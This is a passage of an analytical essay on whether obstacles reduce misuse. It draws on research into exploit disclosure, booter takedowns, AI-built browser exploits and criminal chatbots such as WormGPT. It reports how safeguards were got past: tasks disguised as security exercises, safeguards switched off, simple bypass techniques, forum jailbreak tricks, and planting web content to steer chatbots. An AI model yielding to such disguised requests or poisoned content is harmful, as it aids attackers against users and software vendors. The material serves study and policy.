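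Safer browsers made every kit less profitable at once, because kits depended on out-of-date browsers and plug-ins. Browser makers began installing updates automatically and gradually removed plug-ins, and Adobe stopped supporting Flash, one of the kits' most common targets, at the end of 2020. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, describes the industry's aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. If the success rate drops from one visit in ten to one in a thousand, an infection that cost three cents now costs $3, whichever kit the customer rents.

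### Attacks before and after disclosure

Security researchers also publish exploits, along with descriptions of the flaws behind them. They do this to prove that a flaw is real, to push the vendor to fix it, and to let defenders test their own systems. Attackers can read this material too. People have argued about whether publishing exploits does more harm than good since long before language models existed, and there is more data on this than on the effects of most other misuse guides.

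The most dramatic figures come from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), which used records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. The records listed programs downloaded since February 2008, including malicious ones that nobody recognised at the time. Bilge and Dumitras took files that Symantec later linked to known flaws and looked up when each had first appeared. If a file appeared before its flaw was publicly announced, someone had been using the flaw in secret.

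The researchers found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were used this way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. For 15 of the flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The researchers also found that, in a broader group of flaws exploited after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days.

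The range is so wide partly because the study measured attacks differently before and after disclosure. The researchers counted downloads of files they could identify in hindsight for the period before disclosure, and detections by antivirus software, which could by then recognize the attacks, for the period after. Attackers often vary their files to avoid recognition, so counting downloads would miss many of the early variants. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better detection by Symantec rather than more attacks.

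The study also cannot show what would have happened without disclosure. An attacker with a secret flaw has a reason to use it sparingly, since each use might reveal it, and that reason disappears once the flaw is public. Bilge and Dumitras mention a 2011 case in which attackers sent one exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before its disclosure, apparently to use it while it was still effective. For the four flaws where the researchers knew when exploit code became public, the code appeared within a day of the flaw's disclosure, so these data cannot separate the effect of describing a flaw from the effect of publishing code for it.

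### Telling everyone or telling the vendor

A better test compares flaws that became public in different ways. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure, where the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, where the vendor or security companies hear first. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a seminar summary of the same title by Bhattacharya. They built separate statistical models for how fast attacks spread among the firms, how likely a firm was on any given day to suffer its first attack, and the total number of attacks.

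Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, and attacks started and ended sooner after full disclosure. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the work, found slightly fewer total attacks under full disclosure.

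In their summary for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers attribute the early end of the attacks to quicker defence. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so if they gave up sooner, firms had probably protected themselves sooner. That is a reasonable reading, although the alerts record attacks and not repairs.

Harm can still increase when the total number of attacks stays the same, because more computers are unpatched in the first week than in the tenth. If full disclosure brings attacks forward by more than it brings patching forward, more attacks succeed. We can't tell from the alerts whether this happens, because most of them record attempts, successful or not. People who discover flaws also choose how to disclose them, and those who tell everyone at once may tend to find different kinds of flaws from those who go to the vendor.

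Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study measured the effect of publishing early but not the effect of never publishing. AI safeguards that only delay misuse raise a similar question about timing.

### Published code and packaged code

A third body of research compares flaws with and without public exploit code. It began because organisations have far more flaws than they have time to fix, and the usual severity score indicates how bad an attack would be but not how likely it is. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, built a model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within a year of its publication.

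One study examined 25,159 software flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Security companies' sensors recorded attacks on 3.7% of them within twelve months. The share was 16.5% for flaws with published exploit code, and 37.1% for flaws whose exploit had been built into a ready-made testing tool that a user could run with little understanding. The same figures imply a rate of about 2.4% for flaws without published code.

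The model also adjusts for other things that attract attackers, including the software's maker, the type of flaw and the number of web pages that discuss it. After this adjustment, the odds of exploitation were about 4.5 times as high for flaws with published code and about 7.4 times as high for flaws with a packaged exploit. The paper works through the example of BlueKeep, a famous Windows flaw that had both, and the model gives it a 95% chance of exploitation. The same calculation gives 73% with published code but no packaged exploit, and 37% with neither.

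Those 58 points are a correlation, and there are good reasons to think they overstate the effect of publishing exploit code, although Jacobs and colleagues suggest using the model to estimate how much a release of code would raise the probability of attack. Researchers prefer to write exploits for important flaws, which are also the ones attackers want. The model accounts for whether exploit code existed but not whether it came before the first attack, and some people publish code because attacks have already begun. Detection could also inflate the figures, because the sensors mostly detect attacks that match a pattern they have been given, and published code makes those patterns easier to write.

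In the raw counts, five in six flaws with published exploit code had no recorded attack within the year. At least 49% of the flaws that attackers did exploit had neither published code nor a packaged exploit in the sources the researchers searched, so skilled attackers evidently write their own exploits or buy them privately.

A later, much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. For the third version of the system, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, used 192,035 flaws and six and a half years of attack records. Attackers had exploited 12,243 of the flaws, or 6.4%, while 24,133 had public exploit code. So even if every exploited flaw had public code, attackers would have exploited only about half of the flaws that had it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that the scoring system still considers whether public code exists.

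Together, the three lines of research make it likely that publishing a method makes attacks happen sooner and lets more people carry them out. They are much weaker evidence that it increases the total number of attacks. We would also expect the jump from 16.5% to 37.1% if many attackers can run a tool but cannot adapt somebody else's code, though the packaged exploits may just have been for the flaws most attractive to attackers.

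### The case for publishing anyway

Almost everyone in the disclosure debate accepts that publishing a flaw leads to more attacks, at least for a while. Bilge and Dumitras point out that supporters of full disclosure rely on this, because the threat of attacks gives vendors a reason to patch quickly. Otherwise a vendor can delay fixing a flaw that customers don't know about. One study Bilge and Dumitras cite found that 80% of the flaws disclosed in 2007 had been discovered more than 30 days earlier.

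Secrecy also protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. Criminals or governments had known about the 18 flaws in *Before We Knew It* for ten months on average, while the victims had no patch and no warning. Ransbotham and Mitra's LSE article adds that there is no clear line between people who should know about a flaw and people who shouldn't, and that a secret is hard to keep once anyone has been told. Even a finished patch takes a long time to reach everyone. The 2023 EPSS paper cites a survey in which the typical company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Such a company has to prioritize, and public exploit code is one of the better signs of which flaws to fix first.

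Economists disagree about when the benefits of public disclosure outweigh the harms. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to show that people who only want to minimise their own losses may choose full public disclosure, and that under some conditions this leaves society better off. Bilge and Dumitras discuss two other theoretical papers, which reached opposite conclusions about whether vendors would respond by patching promptly. The balance depends largely on how fast defenders react compared with attackers, which differs between a large bank and a dentist's office. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm.

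As a compromise, many organisations give the vendor time to prepare a fix before they publish the details. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. In May 2026, Mozilla released some reports early because it thought other software makers urgently needed to see what AI models could now find.

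The defenders' argument also applies to AI models. Like other forms of secrecy, a refusal can withhold information from student defenders and incident responders that attackers may already have.

### Published fixes as instructions

The compromise relies on a fix being safe to publish even when the exploit is not. Publishing a fix was never completely safe, because it shows where the flaw was. Bilge and Dumitras mentioned in 2012 that attackers sometimes built exploits by studying patches. But this took skill and time, and most users had the update before many attackers could finish.

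*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested whether this still holds. It used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers work in the open, so their fixes become visible before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each version came out. It produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

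The $1,000 leaves out the cost of getting started. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials. Spread over six versions, that is nearly $17,000 each. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make further attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about $100,000, though Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions.

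Even so, the experiment changes what counts as a misuse guide. Nobody wrote the Firefox fixes to teach an attack, and few readers could have used them for one, but the model supplied the missing skill. A refusal would therefore have mattered even though the fixes were public, at least until everyone had access to a capable model without a working safeguard.

Anthropic reports that its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and full attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The company's public models could also build some exploits, but only because the testers had switched off the safeguards. Those safeguards were therefore withholding something useful to attackers, even though anyone could read the fixes.

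Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM 5.3 at any company that offered it, including Z.ai. They had thinly disguised the task as a security exercise, so they did not test an openly criminal request. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's experience is consistent with this finding. Z.ai had recognised the danger itself. It held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's protections, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

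Restricting Mythos gave defenders time, which is most of what a safeguard can do when open-weight models are months behind. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. But each flaw needs a fix, and a model like GLM 5.3 can work from any fix that becomes public before users have it. Finding flaws early therefore helps much less if the updates arrive late.

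Ament and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the exploits took less than two days. Following Epoch's advice would require a little more secrecy than open development usually allows, but for days rather than months, and the old argument for telling defenders would still mostly hold.

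The experiment did not involve criminals, and a beginner is unlikely to spend $100,000 on preparation. But beginners could avoid that expense by renting from a supplier who pays it once, as in the exploit-kit trade. With weekly browser updates, the supplier would need about four new exploits a month. If each still cost $1,000, eight customers paying Blackhole's old monthly rent would cover the cost.

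## Booter services, which sell attacks to order

Criminals have long rented out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters, or stressers, sell these attacks by subscription to customers who need no technical skill. If obstacles matter only while a technique is hard to use, they should barely reduce these attacks. Police forces, a payment company and a forum owner have all put obstacles in the way of booters, and researchers counted the attacks before and after.

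### Cheap attacks and tedious upkeep

According to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20, and each attack is strong enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). Customers include gamers who want to knock an opponent offline and teenagers who want to disrupt a school's online exam. Many wrongly think using a booter is legal, and operators claim to sell a way for customers to test their own servers. Most booters earn very little, but the two operators of vDOS, a large booter, reportedly made more than $600,000 in two years.

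The source code of many booters has leaked, so the software is not scarce. Customers pay for somebody else to keep the servers running. In conference slides, Collier and colleagues describe this work as tedious and low in status, and note that it takes mid-level administrative skills. They recommend that police target the people who do it. Such people can be hard to replace, because anyone able to run servers can also find a legal job. After police seized one booter, its operator used its chat channel to look for freelance programming work.

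A few suppliers carry out many of the attacks that booters sell. Many small booters only take orders and pass them to a larger one. After a mass seizure of booter sites in December 2022, Vu and colleagues could see the automated orders still arriving at the seized sites, and 97% of them had been going to ten services. Taking down one large supplier can therefore disable several booters that the police did not seize.

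### What happened to attack numbers

Collier and colleagues counted attacks in two ways. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers run decoys that imitate these computers and record the targets. The second count came from the running totals of attacks that booters display to convince customers the service is genuine. Operators can inflate these totals, but Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, explains in *Evidence based policing (of booters)* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2022) that cheats tend to add half a million attacks now and then, which is obvious in weekly figures. Both counts showed large drops at the same times and of the same duration.

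The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal variation, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. They found five, each after a widely reported event. The table adds two later rounds of seizures that Vu and colleagues studied. The last column spreads each drop over a full year, assuming attacks otherwise came at an even rate.

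| Event | Date | Drop in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing over vDOS | December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Seizure of Webstresser, with arrests | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| Sentencing over Mirai, with other police actions | October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
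| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |
| Police seize 49 domains | December 2022 | 20–40% | up to 6 weeks | 2–5% |
| Police seize 13 domains | May 2023 | no clear effect | – | – |

The longest drop came after the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. He did so after a phone call from an FBI agent. The closure took no booter offline, but it made a working one harder to find. It may not explain the whole drop, since police had arrested the vDOS operators seven weeks earlier.

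Police seized Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation. The deepest drop in attacks followed court cases over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, but other police actions came at about the same time. That drop was 47% in Poland and too small to distinguish from chance in France and Russia. Collier and colleagues conclude that news of sentences has no consistent effect.

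Some of the matches could be coincidences, because the researchers found the drops first and then looked for causes. The December 2018 result has independent support from *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and also found a temporary fall. That fall was smaller, possibly because the study did not adjust for seasonal variation.

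### Warnings and blocked payments

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people there searched for booters. The adverts warned that booter attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing throughout 2017, but they stopped growing during the campaign, while growth in the United States sped up by more than a quarter. Attacks on British targets began to rise again in August, about two months after the adverts ended. A court had sentenced a British teenager over the booter vDOS in the month the campaign began, but that sentence could hardly account for half a year without growth.

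The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think the adverts discouraged newcomers more than existing customers, which is plausible because newcomers are the ones searching for booters. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed, short-term results, so the British figures may be unusually good.

PayPal also closed accounts that booters used to take payments. Collier and colleagues cite a study by Brunt and colleagues, which found that only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. vDOS still sold the same attacks, and customers only had to learn another way to pay. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a different booter, and vDOS probably remained profitable. Even so, the loss of so many customers resembles Alexander's example of shoppers who never claim their $200 rebate.

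### Sites that returned without their visitors

The seizures of December 2022 were much larger than those of 2018. Police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. British police also set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had seized in December.

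Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name. All 11 in the second round came back, typically within two days. An operator who has kept the servers needs only a new web address, and some operators had already bought spares.

The revived sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals had, but attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. The initial drop in attacks ranged from about 18% on the booters' own counters to half at one network of decoys. Because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, Vu and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

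Visits can collapse while attacks recover because many visitors may never have bought an attack, and a small group of committed customers may order most of them. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters, none of which gained much of the market. They also found that 75% of the internet addresses that visited a seized site tried only one such site. These records omit anyone who went straight to a booter that was still running, so they cannot show what share of customers gave up.

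Many customers seem to have been neither skilled nor careful. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's location. One customer's program was still sending orders to a site months after the police had seized it.

Some effects may outlast the drop in attacks. The other 23 booters had not returned by the end of the study, and forum members had largely stopped claiming that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. This change in attitude built up over several years and many operations, so nobody can attribute it to any one operation.

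The trade continues, however. American authorities seized the booter NightmareStresser in September 2026, after seizing one of its domains in 2022. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users and reports hundreds of attacks since 2022. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands, which seems more likely for a service of that size.

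Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) accepts that police probably cannot eliminate booters, but argues that turning them from a casual tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals would be a win. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that attacks have become fewer but more intense, and partly credits the police for the drop in number. That would be a mixed result, since a few very powerful attacks can do more damage than many weak ones.

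### Few criminal skills are as easy to buy

Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, tested whether a criminal can buy any skill for $20, as booters might suggest. They studied about 44,000 listings from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, and used buyers' reviews to estimate minimum sales. They reasoned that something is a commodity if one seller's version is as good as another's, so that strangers can trade it in a single purchase without trusting each other. They also listed 13 components that common criminal businesses need, such as malicious software, hosting and ways to turn stolen data into cash.

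Ten of the components were on sale. The researchers found no offers for the other three, which included the customer service that extortionists provide to their victims. Stolen card details and other ways of getting cash made up about $7.9 million of the $8.5 million in sales between criminals. The other nine components brought in about $610,000 over the whole period, including less than $18,000 from exploits.

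Guides sold far better than most tools, bringing in $2.6 million, or about $46 per review. The best-selling topics were Bitcoin deals, making money and scamming. Unlike Terbium's counts of listings, these reviews show that people bought guides, though not that the methods worked. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that buying a guide is not outsourcing, because the buyer still has to do the work.

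The FBI estimated that ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, earned more than $1 billion in 2016. The parts for such a business seemed to be on sale cheaply in these markets, yet trade in them grew only modestly. The researchers infer that some essential steps were still hard to buy. Criminals may instead have bought what they needed elsewhere, since these markets suit neither subscriptions nor deals that depend on trust. Booters, for example, mostly sell from their own websites.

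This unevenness affects what a model's safeguards can prevent. When a booter will disrupt a gamer's connection for $20 a month, a chatbot's refusal to help with the same attack prevents very little. The refusal becomes more useful when police action makes booters harder to find, because would-be customers might otherwise turn to the chatbot. Safeguards could also matter more for steps that nobody sells, if a model can perform them.

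### How often crime moves elsewhere

The simple cost model assumed that every blocked offender switches to the next cheapest route. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit. Some evaluations checked for several side effects, giving 574 observations. Such switching, called displacement, appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime that the measure had not targeted also fell, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thefts of Hyundais without the software update fell in this way.

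The 26% is a share of observations rather than offenders, so a study could report displacement even if most of the blocked offenders stopped. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

The review is weaker evidence for online crime. Nearly half of its checks tested whether crime had moved to another place, which is harder for a burglar, who has to travel to an unfamiliar street, than for a booter customer, who only has to find another website. Switching from a chatbot to a written guide is closer to a change of tactics, which appeared in 22% of the 49 checks for it, a small sample. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* adds that researchers may miss a switch to crimes that are hard to detect, including internet fraud. The Center's *Appendix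 A* warns that many of the evaluations had weak designs and notes that the review left out projects based on targeted police tactics. The review's findings therefore apply more directly to obstacles such as AI safeguards than to booter seizures.

According to the center, offenders who want money are more likely to look for a substitute, while opportunists and people acting on emotion are more likely to stop. That could explain why so many booter operators returned when most of their visitors did not. It also suggests that a chatbot's refusal would deter an angry teenager more often than a professional fraudster.

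### Live services and downloaded copies

A booter needs working servers, a web address and a way to take payments, and losing any of these interrupts service to all its customers. A guarded chatbot is also a live service, but the company running it wants to prevent misuse and can close accounts every day without a warrant. By contrast, four years passed between the mass seizures of booters in 2018 and 2022. Safeguards should therefore hold up better than booter takedowns as long as offenders depend on that company. Criminals who resell chatbot access are more like booters, since they also have customers to keep and a supplier that can cut them off.

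A guide or a model on someone's own computer has no such weak point. The Mirai malware falls between these and booter services. Its source code appeared on HackForums in September 2016, and three weeks later attackers used a Mirai network to disrupt Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. The code could not be withdrawn, even after its creators were sentenced two years later, but anyone using it still had to build and maintain a network of hijacked devices.

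Police can sometimes disrupt such a network even when it has no central server. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) describes an operation against Sality, whose infected machines communicated directly with each other. It took investigators years to redirect the machines' traffic away from the criminals.

A downloaded model needs no network, only a sufficiently powerful computer. People without one can rent a copy from a hosting company. The company could screen requests and ban users as a developer does, but those offering GLM 5.3 did not refuse Epoch AI's disguised exploit work. Nobody else can switch off a model running on a private machine. Blackhole's leaked code soon became outdated because it contained a fixed set of exploits, but a downloaded model has general skills that its user can apply to flaws that become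 public years later.

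## Cybercrime forums and illicit chatbots

A booter lets a teenager who knows nothing about networks knock a rival offline. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, security companies and journalists warned that chatbots would similarly let unskilled people commit hacking and fraud. Hughes and colleagues compared these warnings with what people on cybercrime forums told each other about AI, and found much more interest in using it than success in doing so.

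The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study of CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of over 100 million posts from underground forums. The forums cover account theft, romance scams, cheating at video games and many other topics. A search for AI-related words found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. The search was deliberately broad, and words like "model" and "prompt" also matched threads that had little to do with AI.

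Two researchers closely read 3,203 of these threads. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics, and used an open-weight AI model to select the other 2,603, which seemed to be about programming or hacking with AI. The threads selected by the model were longer and more detailed, and about 80% were relevant. Reading only those would have been misleading, because the random samples showed that talk of programming with AI was fairly rare and that forum members more often used AI for other things, which the model had not been set to look for. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

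Dupont, Whelan and Paquette found a similar mixture of curiosity and doubt in more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period. Their abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* (2026), describes growing interest in criminal uses of AI alongside worries about whether it works and whether it exposes its users.

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted AI-related words in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum. The words appeared in 0.30% of about 373,000 posts and comments from 2018 to January 2026, and almost all the mentions came after ChatGPT's release. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions, while a community about defrauding banks had three and one about money laundering had five. The paper's abstract describes AI as saturating the communities where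 people build up knowledge, but even in the hacking community only about 1% of posts and comments mentioned it. Word counts are a poor measure of use, because a fraudster who has ChatGPT polish an email has no reason to mention it on Dread.

### Beginners and skilled users

Beginners had good reason to prefer ready-made scripts to AI coding tools. A finished script comes with other users' reports on whether it works, and the beginner only has to run it. Code from a chatbot may need testing and repair, which a beginner cannot do.

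People who could already program got more out of the models. They tended to split a job into small, ordinary steps and ask for help with each. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for listing email subject lines, and none did quite what he wanted. ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most success stories were like this and came from members' day jobs or hobbies. For people with some skill, the chatbot replaced searching for error messages and looking up commands.

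The researchers found no credible account of a model discovering a new software flaw or significantly improving an attack program. When one member posted a supposedly undetectable program written with AI, another replied that a security analyst facing such programs could work just an hour a day.

Better programming would not have changed these businesses much anyway, since they depend more on finding customers, keeping servers running and avoiding detection. AI played its largest role in get-rich-quick schemes that were already highly automated. Members used it to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, write e-books and keep up conversations in romance scams. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots, which now offered companionship directly.

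Most of these requests, like those for generic programming, contain nothing a safeguard would catch. The University of Edinburgh also reports early signs that forum members can influence what mainstream chatbots tell other people by planting material on websites the chatbots draw on. This doesn't require asking a chatbot for anything forbidden.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and closely read another 575 threads. Programming with AI, mostly with Anthropic's Claude, had become common on the forums at about the same time as in ordinary software companies. Skill still made a large difference. Newcomers complained that they could not get useful results from the tools, and more members had AI-written projects that they struggled to maintain. Others announced finished programs and then found that nobody would pay for them, probably because the ability to produce software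 is worth less when everyone can produce more of it.

There is at least one exception to the rule that AI helps skilled users more. Anthropic (2025) described North Koreans who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western companies, so that their salaries would fund the state's weapons programmes. Such workers used to need years of training. These ones seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. Anthropic inferred their lack of skill from their questions, one of which was what a smiley face meant. Unlike a beginner on a crime forum, they had an employer to tell them what to build and colleagues to review the results. Their work was also ordinary programming, so there was no reason for a model to refuse it.

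### WormGPT and its imitators

If safeguards were all that held beginners back, a chatbot without them should have been very successful. WormGPT, the best-known chatbot of this kind, went on sale in mid-2023 on HackForums, which had once hosted adverts for booters. Its seller promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff".

Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, interviewed the man behind WormGPT, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had previously sold data-stealing software. He claimed about 200 paying customers, at prices from €500 to €5,000. He also admitted that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it was no different from other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. He said its only advantage was a large dataset. By then he had added safeguards of his own, blocking requests about ransomware, drug trafficking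 and several other subjects, but he still told forum members that WormGPT would write malware that antivirus programs missed.

According to Information Security Buzz, WormGPT shut down that August, after Krebs had named its creator. Hughes and colleagues quote a similar admission from people who claimed to have developed a much-publicised criminal chatbot. The self-described developers wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on a model anyone could download, and that a well-known trick would get answers at least as good from ChatGPT.

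*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced 84 payments to WormGPT between 20 July and 12 September 2023, totalling $28,325, or about $337 each. These figures are hard to reconcile with 200 customers paying at least €500 each, though some may have paid by other means. Some of the 84 payments may also have bought nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT and two similar products but never received it, and other buyers reported the same experience with WormGPT. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, which examined four forums and marketplaces, likewise found members accusing the sellers of WormGPT's imitators of running scams.

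*Malla*'s often-cited count of 212 malicious AI products includes only 14 services advertised on underground markets. The other 198 were custom chatbots published on two mainstream hosting platforms. The researchers searched for chatbots with suspicious names or descriptions and counted those that produced something usable in at least one of three attempts at a malicious request. These chatbots had many users, but the researchers could not tell how many were criminals and how many were just curious.

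At least four of the 14 services ran on OpenAI's models, so their customers were paying a middleman for access to models from the company whose safeguards they wanted to avoid. The small booters that passed their orders to a bigger one were also middlemen. Three services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, though nothing suggests that OpenAI retired the models to shut those services down. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked.

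Sellers have kept using the WormGPT name. Information Security Buzz reports that later versions ran on Grok and Mixtral, existing models from mainstream AI companies. Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a version that went on sale in September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. Unit 42 also tested a free rival whose creator claimed more than 500 registered users.

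Unit 42 argues that such products have removed some of the skill barriers to cybercrime. Its researchers got both chatbots to write convincing scam messages and working attack scripts, though it calls some of the scripts rudimentary. Experts wrote the prompts, so the tests do not show that a beginner could use the output to break into a company. Unit 42 also belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against the threat. Hughes and colleagues looked for beginners who had succeeded with these chatbots and found no significant evidence of any. They did find many requests for free access and many complaints that the code did not work.

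### Friction, and who feels it

Interest in purpose-built criminal chatbots fell on the forums from early 2024, and members turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models. They had some early success, but in late 2024 the tricks that worked became scarce and short-lived. Many members switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where a trick keeps working because the model never changes. These models gave worse answers, ran slowly and needed powerful hardware. Members also found that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than American ones. By mid-2026 the tricks for mainstream models had become elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were working.

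Hughes and colleagues say this friction hinders large, lasting operations, but they do not claim that it stops determined attackers. They also note that some forum members charged for AI-made sexual images, which suggests that customers could not easily make the images themselves.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding about beginners. If offenders choose the easiest option, refusing to write a script stops hardly anybody when a ready-made one is easier to use. Safeguards therefore explain little of why beginners aren't writing their own malicious software. They probably help more where no finished product exists, or where an offender needs thousands of different messages and would be interrupted every few days when a jailbreak stopped working.

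The study may also underestimate how much models could help beginners. Forum members could choose between strong models with safeguards and weaker models without them. Hardly anyone had reliable access to a strong model that would answer anything, so the forums contain little evidence of what a beginner could achieve with one. Safeguards may have caused some of the failures that look like a lack of skill, though not all of them, because beginners also struggled with ordinary programming that no safeguard would block. Their failures therefore do not show that developers could remove the safeguards without consequences.

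The study does not compare crime with and without safeguards, whereas the booter research compared attacks before and after police action. Its evidence for friction is offenders' complaints and the workarounds they put up with. That is decent evidence that safeguards are a nuisance to offenders, but it cannot show how many crimes they prevented.

### Learning from other people

Many newcomers to cybercrime forums came for company and standing, which a chatbot cannot provide, even if it can patiently teach hacking at any hour. Long threads about criminal chatbots were largely entertainment. Members speculated about the future or showed off how readily a chatbot had discussed crime, usually in very general terms.

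Some forum owners added their own chatbots to revive declining sites, and many members objected. One wrote that plenty of websites already let people talk to an AI and that he came to the forum for human interaction. Members were also annoyed by people who posted long AI-written explanations to improve their reputations.

Long-time forum members also know which sellers cheat and which methods have stopped working, and much of that never gets into a guide. Sundriyal and colleagues found that on Dread, the 8.8% of users who were active in at least three stages of the fraud business wrote 48.4% of all the posts and comments. More than 70% of users posted in only one of the nine communities. A newcomer who wants to know how the stages fit together therefore depends on a fairly small group of prolific members.

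This limits the effect of both safeguards and illicit chatbots. Someone whose question a model refuses can still join a forum where others will answer it, and using an illicit chatbot does not make anyone part of such a community. But someone who wants to act alone, or is too ashamed to ask other people, may rely on a chatbot much more than these forum members did.

### What silence on the forums can show

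Much of the case against panic rests on what the researchers did not find. They found no market for AI tools that run a booter or manage a network of hijacked computers, and hardly any shared advice on using models to write malware. They argue that if such methods worked, forum members would be selling them or boasting about them, because both bring money and status.

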